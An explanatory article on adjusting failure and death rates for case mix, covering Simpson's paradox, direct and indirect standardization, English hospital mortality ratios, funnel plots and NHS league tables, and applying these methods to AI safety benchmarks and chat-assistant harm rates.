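# Standardizing and reweighting AI safety measurements to a target population of users and uses

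## Why a failure rate depends on who is using the system

Standardization and reweighting are statistical methods for comparing rates between groups that differ in their make-up. Epidemiologists use them to compare death rates in old and young populations, hospital statisticians to compare hospitals whose patients arrive more or less sick, and pollsters to estimate the views of a whole electorate from an unrepresentative sample. Developers and outside researchers publish failure rates for AI systems, such as harmful replies per 100,000 replies from a chat assistant or crashes per million miles for a driverless car. Comparing these rates raises the same problem, because they depend on who uses the system and for what, as well as on the system itself. A chat assistant has few chances to seriously harm someone who wants a soup recipe, but many more to harm someone in a mental-health crisis.

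A *stratum* is a group of cases, such as conversations about self-harm or miles driven on freeways, with its own failure rate. The *mix* is the share of all use that falls in each stratum; hospital statisticians call this the *case mix*. The *target population* is the users and uses that somebody wants to draw a conclusion about, such as one product's traffic next month. The *crude rate* is failures divided by total use, with no adjustment for mix.

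### Every overall rate is a weighted average

Any crude rate breaks down in the same way:

R = Σ wₛ × rₛ

The overall failure rate is R = Σₛ wₛrₛ, where wₛ is the share of use in stratum s and rₛ is the failure rate within that stratum. This is true by arithmetic for any system, as long as the strata cover all use without overlapping. A change in the shares can therefore change R even if the system stays the same. With two strata, R = r₁ + w₂ × (r₂ − r₁), so the effect of a shift in use is proportional to the gap between the two stratum rates.

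Test results for two older language models show how much the mix of questions can matter. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. If a tenth of a hypothetical user's questions resemble the second test and the rest resemble the first, the formula gives nearly equal failure rates of 12.7% for GPT-4o and 10.6% for Sonnet 4.5. If nine-tenths resemble the second test, the rates are 41.2% and 15.4%.

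A difference in mix can also reverse a comparison. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two chat assistants, A and B. A *turn* is one user message and the reply to it.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies per 100,000 ordinary turns | 10 | 8 |
| Harmful replies per 100,000 distress-related turns | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share of turns that are distress-related | 1% | 5% |
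| Crude rate per 100,000 turns | 19.9 | 47.6 |

B's rate of harmful replies is a fifth lower than A's in both strata, but its crude rate is more than twice as high, entirely because a larger share of its users are distressed. With B's traffic, A would produce 59.5 harmful replies per 100,000 turns. Even one extra percentage point of distress traffic would raise A's crude rate from 19.9 to 29.8.

Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*: a comparison points one way within the strata and the other way once somebody pools them.

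### Reversals in real data

Von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020), in *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*, compared a Chinese study of 44,672 confirmed Covid-19 cases with Italy's first 8,026, as of 9 March 2020. The case fatality rate, the share of confirmed cases that end in death, was 4.4% in Italy and 2.3% in China. Yet Italy's rate was lower in every ten-year age group from the teens upwards. Neither country had recorded a death under ten. The counts, with the age groups under 60 merged, are as follows:

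| Age | Italy: share of cases | Italy: fatality | China: share of cases | China: fatality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 40.3% | 0.1% | 68.9% | 0.6% |
| 60–69 | 18.3% | 2.5% | 19.2% | 3.6% |
| 70–79 | 22.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| 80 and over | 19.1% | 13.2% | 3.2% | 14.8% |
| All | 100% | 4.4% | 100% | 2.3% |

Four in ten Italian cases were people aged 70 or older, compared with roughly one in eight in China. Italy's population is older, and the two countries may also have tested different groups of people.

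A similar reversal has been documented in AI evaluation, though its explanation is messier. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five AI coding agents. Maintainers merged 53.8% of those with a co-author tag, which usually marks a human's involvement, and 79.8% of those without one, so human involvement appeared to lower the merge rate. Within four of the five agents, however, tagged pull requests were merged more often, by 41.2 percentage points for GitHub Copilot and 33.5 for Devin. OpenAI's Codex drove the pooled result because it supplied 65% of the data, had a high merge rate and almost never used the tag.

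Splitting the results by agent does not establish that human help works. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same code repository, Devin's advantage shrank from 33.5 points to 1.6. More than half of Copilot's untagged pull requests were explicit drafts, which nobody would expect a maintainer to merge. Among Copilot pull requests with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the advantage within a repository was 4.8 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, but that comparison included only 38 untagged pull requests, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Splitting by agent corrected one error and left others in place, and each finer split left fewer cases to judge by. Even when a reversal shows that the pooled comparison is misleading, the first stratified comparison may also be wrong.

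Pooling can also hide a difference without reversing it. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be fairer on one attribute makes it less fair on others. The pooled results showed no such side effect. Splitting them by context showed that fairness worsened significantly on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

### Direct and indirect standardization

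There are two classical ways to take the mix out of a comparison. *Direct standardization* applies each product's own stratum rates to one common standard mix, with shares vₛ:

Standardized rate = Σ vₛ × rₛ

The standardized rate is the failure rate a product would show if its use had the standard mix. With a mix of 98% ordinary and 2% distress-related turns, assistant A's failure rate is 29.8 per 100,000 and assistant B's is 23.8, so B's advantage is visible again.

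*Indirect standardization* keeps the product's own mix and borrows the stratum rates from a reference, such as an industry average. If nₛ is the product's amount of use in stratum s and qₛ is the reference rate there, then:

Observed-to-expected ratio = observed failures ÷ Σ nₛ × qₛ

This ratio divides the product's observed failures by the number expected if the reference rates applied to the same use. With A as the reference, B has 47.6 observed failures per 100,000 turns and 59.5 expected, a ratio of 0.80. When the outcome is death, statisticians call this the *standardized mortality ratio*.

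Both calculations can be applied to the Covid-19 counts. Applying Italy's age-specific rates to China's age mix gives a fatality rate of about 1.5%, compared with China's 2.3%. Applying China's rates to Italy's cases gives about 446 expected deaths, compared with 357 observed, a ratio that is again 0.80, by coincidence. Italy's fatality is therefore about a third lower than China's by the first method but only a fifth lower by the second. The results differ because Italy's advantage was large among people in their fifties (0.2% against 1.3%) and small among those over 80, and China's mix gives more weight to the younger group.

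The methods also differ in how much data they need. Italy recorded one death among 891 cases in their forties. Direct standardization scales that death to nearly ten among the 8,571 Chinese cases of the same age, and a second Italian death would have raised the figure to nineteen. Indirect standardization needs only Italy's total deaths and the ages of its cases, so it works better when some groups have little data. However, each ratio it produces is weighted by one product's own mix of users and uses, so comparing the ratios does not give a valid ranking of products.

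Product B is better in every stratum, so it wins under any standard mix, but often no product leads in every stratum. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests of the same kind by type of task. Maintainers accepted 77.9% of Codex's and 61.6% of Devin's overall. Codex led on bug fixes, 83.0% to 45.6%, while Devin led on writing tests, 64.7% to 59.6%, though the difference on tests did not meet the study's significance threshold. Taken at face value, those four rates make Devin the better choice for a team that needs only fixes and tests when tests make up more than 88% of the work. Which agent is better therefore depends on the mix of tasks. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) makes a similar argument about public rankings of language models, where a single average hides groups of users with opposing preferences even if nobody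 manipulates the votes.

Whether to adjust depends on the question, and people who agree on all the figures can still disagree about whether to adjust them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues treat age as a link in a causal chain: the country affects which ages appear among the confirmed cases, and age affects who dies. On that view, the crude gap of 2.2 percentage points is the total effect of country, and the standardized gap is the part of that effect that does not run through age. *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (2024) assumes instead that the figures have a common cause, and concludes that, if this cause takes only two values, China did worse than Italy. The table of deaths by age fits both causal accounts, so it cannot show which is right. The same dispute can arise over an assistant whose design attracts distressed users.

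### What every adjustment needs

All of these formulas apply stratum rates measured in one mix to another, so they work only if those rates stay the same. In Italy, the fatality rates within age groups rose. Applying the rates of 9 March to the ages of all cases confirmed by 26 May predicts an overall fatality rate of 4.7%, whereas the actual rate was 13.7%. The age mix had also changed, but that explained almost none of the rise. The rates for people over 70 had overtaken China's by 12 March, and the wider reversal in the middle of the month coincided with a reported collapse of health care in parts of the country.

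Failure rates measured within each stratum may not hold for a new version of an AI system. They may also differ between groups using the same version, because each stratum contains a mix of prompts. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an experiment in which changing the prompt format without changing its meaning moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Two groups of users could ask the same share of medical questions and still see different failure rates because they phrase the questions differently.

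Every kind of use in the target population must also occur in the sample, a condition called *support*. In Zhao's words, "Weighting cannot replace observations from excluded regions."

The definition of failure also has to be the same on both sides of the comparison, including the written rules, the people or models that apply them, and the treatment of unclear cases. In the coding-agent data, 2,312 pull requests were still open when collection ended, and the study counted them as not merged. Leaving them out narrows the pooled gap from 26.0 points to 21.5. The Covid-19 comparison has a similar weakness in its denominator, because which infections were counted as confirmed cases depended on each country's testing policy.

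Finally, the rates must all use the same *unit of exposure*, which is the unit failures are counted per, such as a turn, a conversation, a user-week or a mile. No fixed factor converts one into another. Suppose an assistant gives 20 harmful replies in 100,000 turns, which make up 10,000 conversations. If each harmful reply falls in a different conversation, 0.2% of conversations contain one. If all 20 fall in four long conversations, the figure is 0.04%. The mix of uses also changes with the unit. If distress-related conversations run five times as long as others and account for 5% of a product's turns, they make up only about 1% of its conversations. A rate per user-week also depends on how much each person uses the product, so a heavy user and an occasional one face different weekly risks at the same rate per turn.

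### The operational profile

Engineers who assess conventional software have long called this mix the *operational profile*. It is the probability distribution of the demands a system meets in use, together with the relevant operating conditions. In the simplest case, where each demand either triggers a failure or does not, Zhao gives the probability of failure on the next demand as a sum over all demands. Each demand contributes its probability times 1 if it triggers a failure and 0 if it does not. This is the weighted average from the start of the section, with one demand in each stratum.

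A score on a test suite is not a rate of failure in use. Many suites exist to find faults, so their makers fill them with hard and suspicious cases, which makes the scores a poor measure of how often users will run into those faults. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults were each triggered, on average, roughly once every 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that is triggered every five years would prevent ten times as many.

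A test suite's average gives some kinds of question more weight than others, even if nobody chose the weights with users in mind. In the reliability study of GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, coding counts for 14.9% of the overall figure and reading comprehension for 85.1%, because those are their shares of the questions. The study presents these shares as a stand-in for missing usage data, not as a description of what people ask. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of invented patient records for medical AI, takes its case mix from teaching material. That material favours diagnostically informative patients, so the benchmark does not reflect how common each disease is.

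Safety benchmarks rarely convert their failure rates into estimates of how often a system fails in actual use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and fails, while treating that proportion as a probability of unsafe behaviour. The paper also gives an example of how the mix of uses affects such scores. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, failed to refuse similar proportions of a benchmark's prompts about sexual content (34.7%) and about violence and extremism (31.8%). In WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, sexual content made up 5.93% of use and violence or extremism 0.79%. Multiplying each failure rate by its category's share of use gives about 2,060 unrefused requests per 100,000 for sexual content and 250 for violence and extremism.

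The eightfold difference comes almost entirely from the mix of requests, and the two categories would probably rank the same even if the estimated shares were well off. The absolute numbers are much less reliable because they assume that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, and that an answer the benchmark counts as a failure would also be a failure in ordinary use. Benchmark authors write prompts that a model should refuse, but a real request that touches on sex or violence may come from a novelist or a history student and deserve an answer.

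## Hospital death rates adjusted for how sick the patients are

Arguments over case mix go back to some of the first published comparisons of hospitals. In the 1863 edition of *Notes on Hospitals*, the English nursing reformer Florence Nightingale printed a table in which 24 London hospitals had about 91 deaths a year per 100 patients and 25 county hospitals had about 39. William Farr, the government statistician behind the figures, had divided a year's deaths by the number of patients in the beds on one day in April. Ten patients who used the same bed in turn therefore counted as one, which made hospitals with faster turnover look deadlier. Doctors criticized this denominator in the medical press. They also objected that London's hospitals took in more serious cases and that the table didn't adjust for this.

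In 1986 the US federal government began publishing lists of hospitals whose death rates among Medicare patients, most of them over 65, were higher or lower than a statistical model predicted. In the first list, the hospital whose death rate was furthest above its prediction was a hospice. The government stopped publishing the lists in 1993. From 1990, New York State published death rates after one operation, coronary bypass surgery, and adjusted them using clinical details that hospitals collected for the purpose.

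England measured death rates across whole hospitals. Brian Jarman and colleagues first calculated a *hospital standardised mortality ratio* (HSMR) for English hospitals in 1999, and the company Dr Foster Intelligence published the ratios in the national press every year from 2001. In 2011 the National Health Service (NHS) added its own version, the *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator* (SHMI), which covers *trusts*, the NHS bodies that each run one or more hospitals.

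### From patient records to expected deaths

Both English measures are observed-to-expected ratios, but they get their expected deaths from a regression model instead of a table of strata. A table soon runs out of patients. Ten age bands, two sexes, planned or emergency admission and seven levels of other illness make 280 cells for each diagnosis, and many would hold one patient or none. *Logistic regression* gets round this by assuming that each risk factor multiplies the odds of death by a fixed amount, whatever else is true of the patient:

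log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = a + b₁x₁ᵢ + b₂x₂ᵢ + …

Here pᵢ is the probability that patient i dies. The x's are the patient's risk factors (1 for an emergency admission, say, and 0 for a planned one), and statisticians estimate a and the b's from the records of all the hospitals together. Raising a risk factor by one multiplies the odds, pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), by e to the power b. Solving the equation for pᵢ gives each patient's risk, and the sum of the risks is the hospital's expected deaths:

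Ratio = 100 × observed deaths ÷ Σ pᵢ

A ratio of 100 means that as many patients died as the model predicted.

The SHMI counts deaths in hospital or within 30 days of discharge. *Stafford Hospital*, in the statistics magazine *Significance*, describes an early version that used a separate regression for each of 140 diagnosis groups, with age, sex, other illnesses, year and type of admission as risk factors. For an otherwise healthy man over 90 admitted as an emergency with a stroke, the model put the risk of death at about 0.3, so 100 such men added 30 to a trust's expected deaths. The risk was roughly half that for a planned admission. The HSMR counts only deaths in hospital, in 56 diagnosis groups that account for about 80% of hospital deaths. It also adjusts for deprivation, previous emergency admissions and palliative care.

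The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. A patient under 75 with a planned admission and no other serious illness has a 2% risk of death. Being 75 or over multiplies the odds by four, an emergency admission by three, and another serious illness by two.

| Patients | Number | Odds of death | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned, under 75 | 600 | 0.020 | 2.0% | 12.0 |
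| Emergency, under 75 | 250 | 0.061 | 5.8% | 14.4 |
| Emergency, 75 or over | 100 | 0.245 | 19.7% | 19.7 |
| Emergency, 75 or over, another serious illness | 50 | 0.490 | 32.9% | 16.4 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 62.5 |

If 70 of these patients die, the ratio is 70 ÷ 62.5 × 100 = 112.

According to the latest English release, *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026), expected deaths are a statistical construct, and the gap between observed and expected deaths, here 7.5, is not a count of deaths that better care would have prevented. *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* (Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer, 2021) proves algebraically that the ratios also cannot safely be used to rank hospitals whose patient mixes differ.

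### Four methods, one set of records

Massachusetts learned how much a hospital's measured death rate depends on who calculates it. The state wanted a hospital-wide death rate for its public report cards, so it gave four commercial vendors the same 2,528,624 discharge records, from October 2004 to September 2007. *Variability in the measurement of hospital-wide mortality rates* (Shahian, Wolf and colleagues, 2010) compared the vendors' results.

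The vendors did not agree on which patients to count. One kept 95% of the discharges and another kept 28%. Two selected such serious cases that the overall death rates among their patients were 4.0% and 5.9%, compared with a state average of 2.1%. The vendors' predictions for individual patients agreed only loosely, with pairwise correlations between 0.46 and 0.70. In 2006, one method classed 28 hospitals as having more deaths than expected, but 12 of those had fewer than expected according to at least one other method.

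The researchers told the state they could not recommend any of the four methods, according to Harvard Medical School, where several of them worked. They had no independent measure of hospital quality to check the methods against, so the study cannot show which methods, if any, were right. It does show that a hospital's standing could depend on which vendor the state chose. England had the same problem on a smaller scale. *Assessing the quality of hospitals* (Black, 2010) points out that for 2007–08, one company gave Basildon and Thurrock Hospital a ratio of 132 and another gave it 107.

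### Risk factors that hospitals record themselves

A regression can adjust only for what hospitals put in their records. Suppose the invented hospital above fails to note the other serious illness of its 50 sickest patients. The predicted risk for each of them falls from 32.9% to 19.7%, and expected deaths fall from 62.5 to 55.9. Actual deaths are still 70, so the ratio rises from 112 to 125. If the coders instead find another serious illness in all 150 of the older emergency patients, expected deaths rise to 75.7 and the ratio drops to 92, again with 70 actual deaths.

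Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, give a more extreme example, also invented. Two hospitals treat identical patients equally well, but one under-records patients' other illnesses, so its ratio is 202 while the other's is 100. The crude death rates were equal, so the adjustment creates the whole difference. This is called the *constant risk fallacy*. The model assumes that a risk factor is associated with the same extra risk at every hospital, when that extra risk varies between hospitals.

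Bad record-keeping is one way for that to happen, and the study's other example is emergency admission, which usually indicates a very sick patient. Some hospitals admit people with minor problems as emergencies and send them home the same day. The model then overestimates how many deaths to expect at those hospitals, which lowers their ratios.

Mohammed and colleagues looked for both effects in about 286,000 admissions to four hospitals in the West Midlands, whose mortality ratios in the first year ranged from 88 to 143. They tested whether the effect of any risk factor still varied between hospitals after accounting for each patient's risk as predicted by the Dr Foster model. The effects of sex and deprivation did not vary, and the effect of age hardly did. The effect of emergency admission varied, and in every hospital and every year the odds of death for emergency patients were higher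 than the model had allowed for, by between 38% and 355%. The share of emergency patients who stayed less than a day ranged from 10.4% to 20.4%. The hospital with the highest mortality ratio had the lowest share in all three years, and the one with the lowest ratio had the highest share in two of them.

In the first two years, the effect of patients' other illnesses also differed between hospitals. The hospital with the lowest ratio recorded the most diagnoses per patient, although its length of stay and crude death rate did not suggest unusually sick patients. As all four hospitals came to record more diagnoses, the differences shrank and were no longer statistically significant. That pattern fits a recording problem better than a real difference between patients. But the evidence comes from four hospitals in one region, and Mohammed and colleagues asked for a national replication. They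 also concede that a risk factor can have a stronger effect in one hospital because that hospital treats those patients badly. The ratio ought to reflect such bad care, but no statistical test can distinguish it from bad coding.

They do offer a rule of thumb that needs no statistics. A risk factor is open to the fallacy if the same patient would have a different recorded value at another hospital. By this rule, the number of recorded illnesses and the label "emergency" are open to it, but age and home address are not.

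The Dr Foster Unit, the Imperial College group behind the method, disputed the criticism in Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009), *Monitoring mortality*. Jarman held that the number of codes per patient has no significant effect on the ratios. But according to Straight Statistics' *The coding maze*, a graph in the unit's reply suggests that it does. The data are widely scattered, but a hospital with 2.5 codes per patient would typically have a ratio 15 to 20 points higher than one with 5.5 to 6.

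*Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* offers better evidence for the defence. It cites a finding that leaving patients' other illnesses out of the model moves the ratio by more than five points in only 16% of trusts. This risk factor therefore matters little for most trusts, but it could still matter a good deal for the list of outliers, since the NHS now flags fewer than 16% of trusts as high.

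#### Palliative care

The largest recorded swings in the ratio of observed to expected deaths come from patients admitted for end-of-life care. If the model treats them as ordinary patients, nearly every one adds far more to observed deaths than to expected deaths. Black reports that English trusts classed an average of 4.5% of the patients who died as end-of-life admissions, that many trusts reported none, and that the highest figure was 22%. One trust reviewed its case notes and found that the true share was 37%. Correcting for this lowered its ratio from 105 to 68.

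That trust may well have been correcting an honest mistake. But a hospital under pressure could make the same change, and nobody could tell from the ratio alone which had happened. Scott (2015), in *Where Does Risk-Adjusted Mortality Fit Into a Safety Measurement Program?*, describes Canadian hospitals whose ratios fell from well above 100 to well below it within a year because they recoded palliative patients, with no change in care. Scott also raises a case that no coding rule settles, that of a patient who needs palliative care because of a disastrous medical error.

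The SHMI leaves palliative coding out of the calculation, which closes the loophole but makes no allowance for trusts that take in many dying patients. When the indicator was new, more than half of the trusts with poor results blamed coding, and palliative care in particular, according to HSJ's *Trusts blame high SHMIs on poor coding*.

A useful precaution is to examine the ratio's observed and expected deaths separately. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) does this for Shropshire and Telford, where the ratio rose from 99 to 118 in a year. Observed deaths had stayed stable, so expected deaths must have fallen by about a sixth. Either the patients had become healthier or the hospital had started recording less about them, so failures on the wards were the wrong place to start an investigation.

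### Whether high ratios point to poor care

Even with perfect coding, a high ratio might not mean that a hospital treats its patients worse. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) is the largest English test of whether it does. The researchers chose 34 trusts from across the range of HSMRs, 10 for 2009 and 24 for 2012–13, and randomly selected 100 deaths from each trust. Experienced doctors with no ties to the trust read the case notes and judged whether better care would probably have prevented each death.

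They judged 123 of the 3,400 deaths (3.6%) avoidable, including four they called definitely avoidable. A ten-point rise in the HSMR was associated with an increase of 0.3 percentage points in the avoidable share (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.7). The estimate for the SHMI was the same, with a slightly wider interval. Neither result was statistically significant.

That does not rule out a link. On a base of 3.6%, an increase of 0.7 points, the top of the interval, would mean a fifth more avoidable deaths. But the study does exclude the popular reading of the ratio, in which the extra deaths are the avoidable ones. Suppose a trust with a ratio of 100 has 100 deaths, 3.6 of them avoidable. If all ten extra deaths at a similar trust with a ratio of 110 were avoidable, the avoidable share there would be 13.6 out of 110, or 12.4%. That is an increase of almost nine points, more than ten times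 the top of the interval.

Two reviewers reading the same notes agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so their judgments were a weak measure of whether a death was avoidable. But even if they missed half of the extra avoidable deaths, the increase would still be about four points. Reviewers could also have looked up a trust's ratio beforehand, though that would tend to make the link look stronger than it was.

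Ranking hospitals by the avoidable deaths found in case reviews instead does not solve the problem. The British government once planned to do this with 2,000 reviews a year, but Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015) judged the plan statistically unsuitable in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*. There were 141 acute trusts at the time, so each would have had about 14 reviews. If 3.6% of deaths were avoidable, the average trust would have been ranked on about half an avoidable death a year.

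#### The case against the ratios, and the screening defence

Lilford and Pronovost (2010) had made the general argument five years earlier in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*. They estimated that about one in 20 deaths was avoidable, so death rates mostly reflect factors other than care. Yet the ratios varied by about 60% across British hospitals, which they thought was far too much for quality to explain. They also noted that hospitals that do well on one standard of care often do badly on another, so staff cannot use a single hospital-wide figure to identify what to fix. A hospital that faces penalties for a high ratio also has a reason to rate its patients as higher risk.

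Defenders of these ratios usually argue that a high one should prompt questions and nothing more. Death is an objective outcome, the data already exist, and the calculation covers every hospital in the country. The strongest example is the 2013 review led by Bruce Keogh, the NHS's medical director. It selected 14 trusts because their ratios had been high for two years running, and it found problems so serious that 11 of them were put into special measures, a form of official intervention.

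Lilford and Pronovost reject screening by regulators, though they find the idea seductive, because "the investigation is itself a sanction". Inspectors who expect faults at a hospital will find some, and they might have found as many at hospitals that nobody inspected. Their example is Mid Staffordshire, a trust whose high death rate helped to trigger an investigation and then a public inquiry into appalling care. They object that nobody looked as hard at other hospitals, though they don't claim the trust was blameless. According to Scott, 21 other British hospitals with similarly high mortality ratios escaped attention, and whistleblowers among staff and patients drew public attention to Mid Staffordshire. Its ratio later fell from 127 to 90, mostly because of coding changes and a different selection of patients, before the trust had completed any substantial remedial work.

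The Keogh review also had no comparison group of trusts with ordinary ratios. Its result of 11 out of 14 means little without knowing how many of 14 average trusts would have failed the same inspection. The one quantitative estimate of how accurately the ratios identify unsafe hospitals comes from a modelling study cited by Scott. In that study, only 8 of every 100 hospitals with above-average death rates were really less safe than average, while 10 of every 11 unsafe hospitals had average or better rates. Those figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that poor care causes few deaths. Hogan and colleagues concluded that nobody should use either ratio as a warning of poor care until it has been tested for that purpose.

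The critics are a small circle. Lilford was also an author of the West Midlands study, and Black was an author of the review of 3,400 deaths. The main defenders of the HSMR are the people who invented it. Both camps accept death rates for some purposes, so they disagree less than it may seem. Lilford and Pronovost accept them for heart surgery and other high-risk procedures that depend on technical skill, where more of the deaths result from the care. New York's original target fits this description.

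### Ranks and funnel plots

Newspapers turn adjusted rates into league tables, but a rank is much less certain than the rate behind it. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998), in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, measured the uncertainty in rank using the adjusted live birth rates of 52 British fertility clinics, which had given 25,730 treatments in a year. For each clinic, they drew a plausible true rate at random from the range its data allowed, then ranked the 52 draws. They repeated this 10,000 times by computer. The middle 95% of a clinic's simulated ranks form a confidence interval for its rank.

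Most of the intervals were very wide. Bourne Hall ranked 25th from the bottom based on 1,315 treatments, but its true rank could have been anywhere from 15th to 36th. Southmead General ranked sixth from the top, but it had only 82 treatments, too few to place it confidently even in the top half. Only one clinic was certain to belong in the bottom quarter. Sheffield's clinic fell 22 places in a year because of a change in its birth rate that was not statistically significant. The ranks were this uncertain even though there were real and substantial differences between the clinics. Pulling each clinic's rate towards the average, a standard remedy for small samples, made little difference.

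Hospital rankings are unstable even in much larger American datasets. *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings* (2021) found that 70% of 3,420 US hospitals moved to a different tenth of the ranking for heart-failure deaths between 2014–2017 and 2015–2018, two periods that shared most of their data. Only 6.3% were statistical outliers.

A *funnel plot* drops the ranking. Each hospital is a point, with its expected deaths on the horizontal axis and its ratio on the vertical. Curved lines mark the range within which chance alone would keep about 95% of hospitals, roughly

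100 × (1 ± 1.96 / √E)

where E is the number of expected deaths. At 100 expected deaths the limits are about 80 and 120, and at 2,500 they are about 96 and 104, which gives the plot its funnel shape. Hospitals inside the lines count as ordinary, and nobody puts them in order.

The weak point is the assumption that only chance separates the ordinary hospitals. With thousands of deaths per trust, the lines are so close together that small leftovers from an imperfect adjustment push many trusts outside. Statisticians therefore add a term for the spread between hospitals:

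100 × (1 ± 1.96 × √(1/E + τ²))

Here τ is the typical size of the differences that remain between hospitals after adjustment, as a proportion. The τ² term does not shrink as E grows, so the wider limits level off and run nearly parallel. *Significance* compared the two versions on the same English data and found that 34 trusts were high with the narrow limits and 10 with the wide ones.

Sources disagree about what τ represents. *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, justifies the wide limits on the grounds that risk adjustment is inevitably imperfect. *Significance* interprets them as the NHS's tacit acceptance that some trusts perform worse than others. Imperfect adjustment and real differences in performance can both contribute to τ, and the data cannot show how much comes from each. Wide limits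 also mean that hospitals are flagged only relative to one another, so none would stand out if all became equally dangerous.

The wider limits are probably still the better choice, because the narrow limits could not reliably identify poor care either. The 118 trusts in the 2026 release averaged about 2,390 deaths each, which gives narrow limits of 96 and 104. If 3.6% of those deaths were avoidable, a trust with twice the usual number of avoidable deaths and nothing else unusual would have a ratio of 103.6, just below the upper limit.

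### English practice in 2026

NHS England still publishes the SHMI. The August 2026 release covers April 2025 to March 2026, with about 9.3 million discharges and 282,000 deaths. By the wide limits, mortality was higher than expected at 11 trusts, as expected at 99 and lower than expected at 8. Five of the 11 had also been high the previous year, and seven of the 8 had been low, so the indicator reflects something lasting, whether that is care, coding or the local population. NHS England calls a high figure a "smoke alarm" that requires investigation, eleven years after Hogan and colleagues asked for a test of the alarm. It also says that an ordinary figure is no evidence of good care.

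The old coding problems remain. Nine trusts had so many invalid diagnosis codes that NHS England advises caution with their figures. Some trusts have also begun to record same-day emergency care in a dataset that the SHMI does not use, and NHS England warns that this may raise their ratios. The likely reason is the reverse of the mechanism that Mohammed and colleagues described. Same-day patients had been adding more to expected deaths than to observed ones, so leaving them out raises the ratio.

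In September 2025, England introduced official league tables of NHS trusts, against three decades of statistical advice. Under NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework*, each trust gets a score from 1 (best) to 4 on a range of measures, including waiting times, finances and, for acute hospitals, mortality. The average score decides which of four segments the trust belongs to, and the tables rank trusts by segment first and then by average score. The separate tables for acute, non-acute and ambulance trusts are a crude form of stratification, since a small rural hospital still shares a table with city teaching hospitals.

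A trust's rank in these tables therefore combines very different things. A trust in deficit cannot be in a segment better than 3, so one with an excellent average score of 1.5 ranks below a solvent trust with 2.3. NHS England publishes confidence intervals, and in its example the rank of one highly placed trust could be anywhere from 3rd to 90th. But those intervals reflect how much a trust's scores vary from one measure to the next. They are wide for a trust that is excellent at some things and poor at others, even if it has millions of patients, so they measure a different kind of uncertainty from Marshall and Spiegelhalter's.

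The Society for Acute Medicine's *SAM "remains deeply concerned" about publication of NHS league tables* (2025) objected on the day of the launch that the tables take too little account of local deprivation. Hospitals in poor areas see sicker patients and have fewer resources to treat them. The tables should adjust for how sick the patients are, since that is part of the patient mix, but a shortage of staff is a feature of the hospital, and adjusting for it would hide a reason why patients there do worse.

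NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* has since given the segments fixed boundaries, at average scores of 1.94, 2.34 and 2.77. In the first year the segments were quartiles, so a trust could change segment because other trusts had improved. NHS England advises against reading a change of segment as improvement or decline, and uses funnel plots to identify trusts whose scores have changed by more than chance would explain. It published the latest tables, which include ranks, on 10 September 2026.

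### The same problems in AI products

A developer that reports failures by type of use decides which stratum each case belongs to, as a hospital does. In the previous section's invented example, 1% of assistant A's turns are distress-related, and its crude rate is 19.9 harmful replies per 100,000 turns. If its own stratum rates serve as the reference, its observed-to-expected ratio is 1. Suppose the developer then adopts a more sensitive classifier that labels another 1% of turns, all ordinary, as distress-related. Expected failures rise to 29.8 per 100,000 and the ratio falls to 0.67, even though the assistant's replies have not changed.

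Direct standardization does not protect against turns being mislabelled as distress-related. The mislabelled turns dilute the distress stratum, lowering its measured rate from 1,000 to 505. With a standard mix of 2% distress-related turns, the assistant's standardized rate drops from 29.8 to 19.9. A hospital that admits patients with minor injuries as emergencies would lower its adjusted death rate in the same way. The developer may not intend this effect, which would also occur if it labelled turns more broadly to catch more people in trouble.

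The West Midlands rule of thumb applies here too. A user's country and the length of the first message would be the same on any product. Whether a conversation counts as distress-related depends on each company's classifier and written definitions, so it would change if the user switched products. An outside auditor could run one classifier over samples from every product, so that developers no longer control the labels. The classifier could still recognise distress better among one product's users than another's, for instance because they write in a different language. Publishing observed and expected failures separately, as Mohammed and Stevens did for Shropshire, would at least show which had changed.

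Counting failures has a similar weakness. NHS England declines to score some patient-safety measures because a high figure may only mean that staff report more openly. A developer that searches its logs harder for harmful replies will find more of them and look worse than a competitor that does not search.

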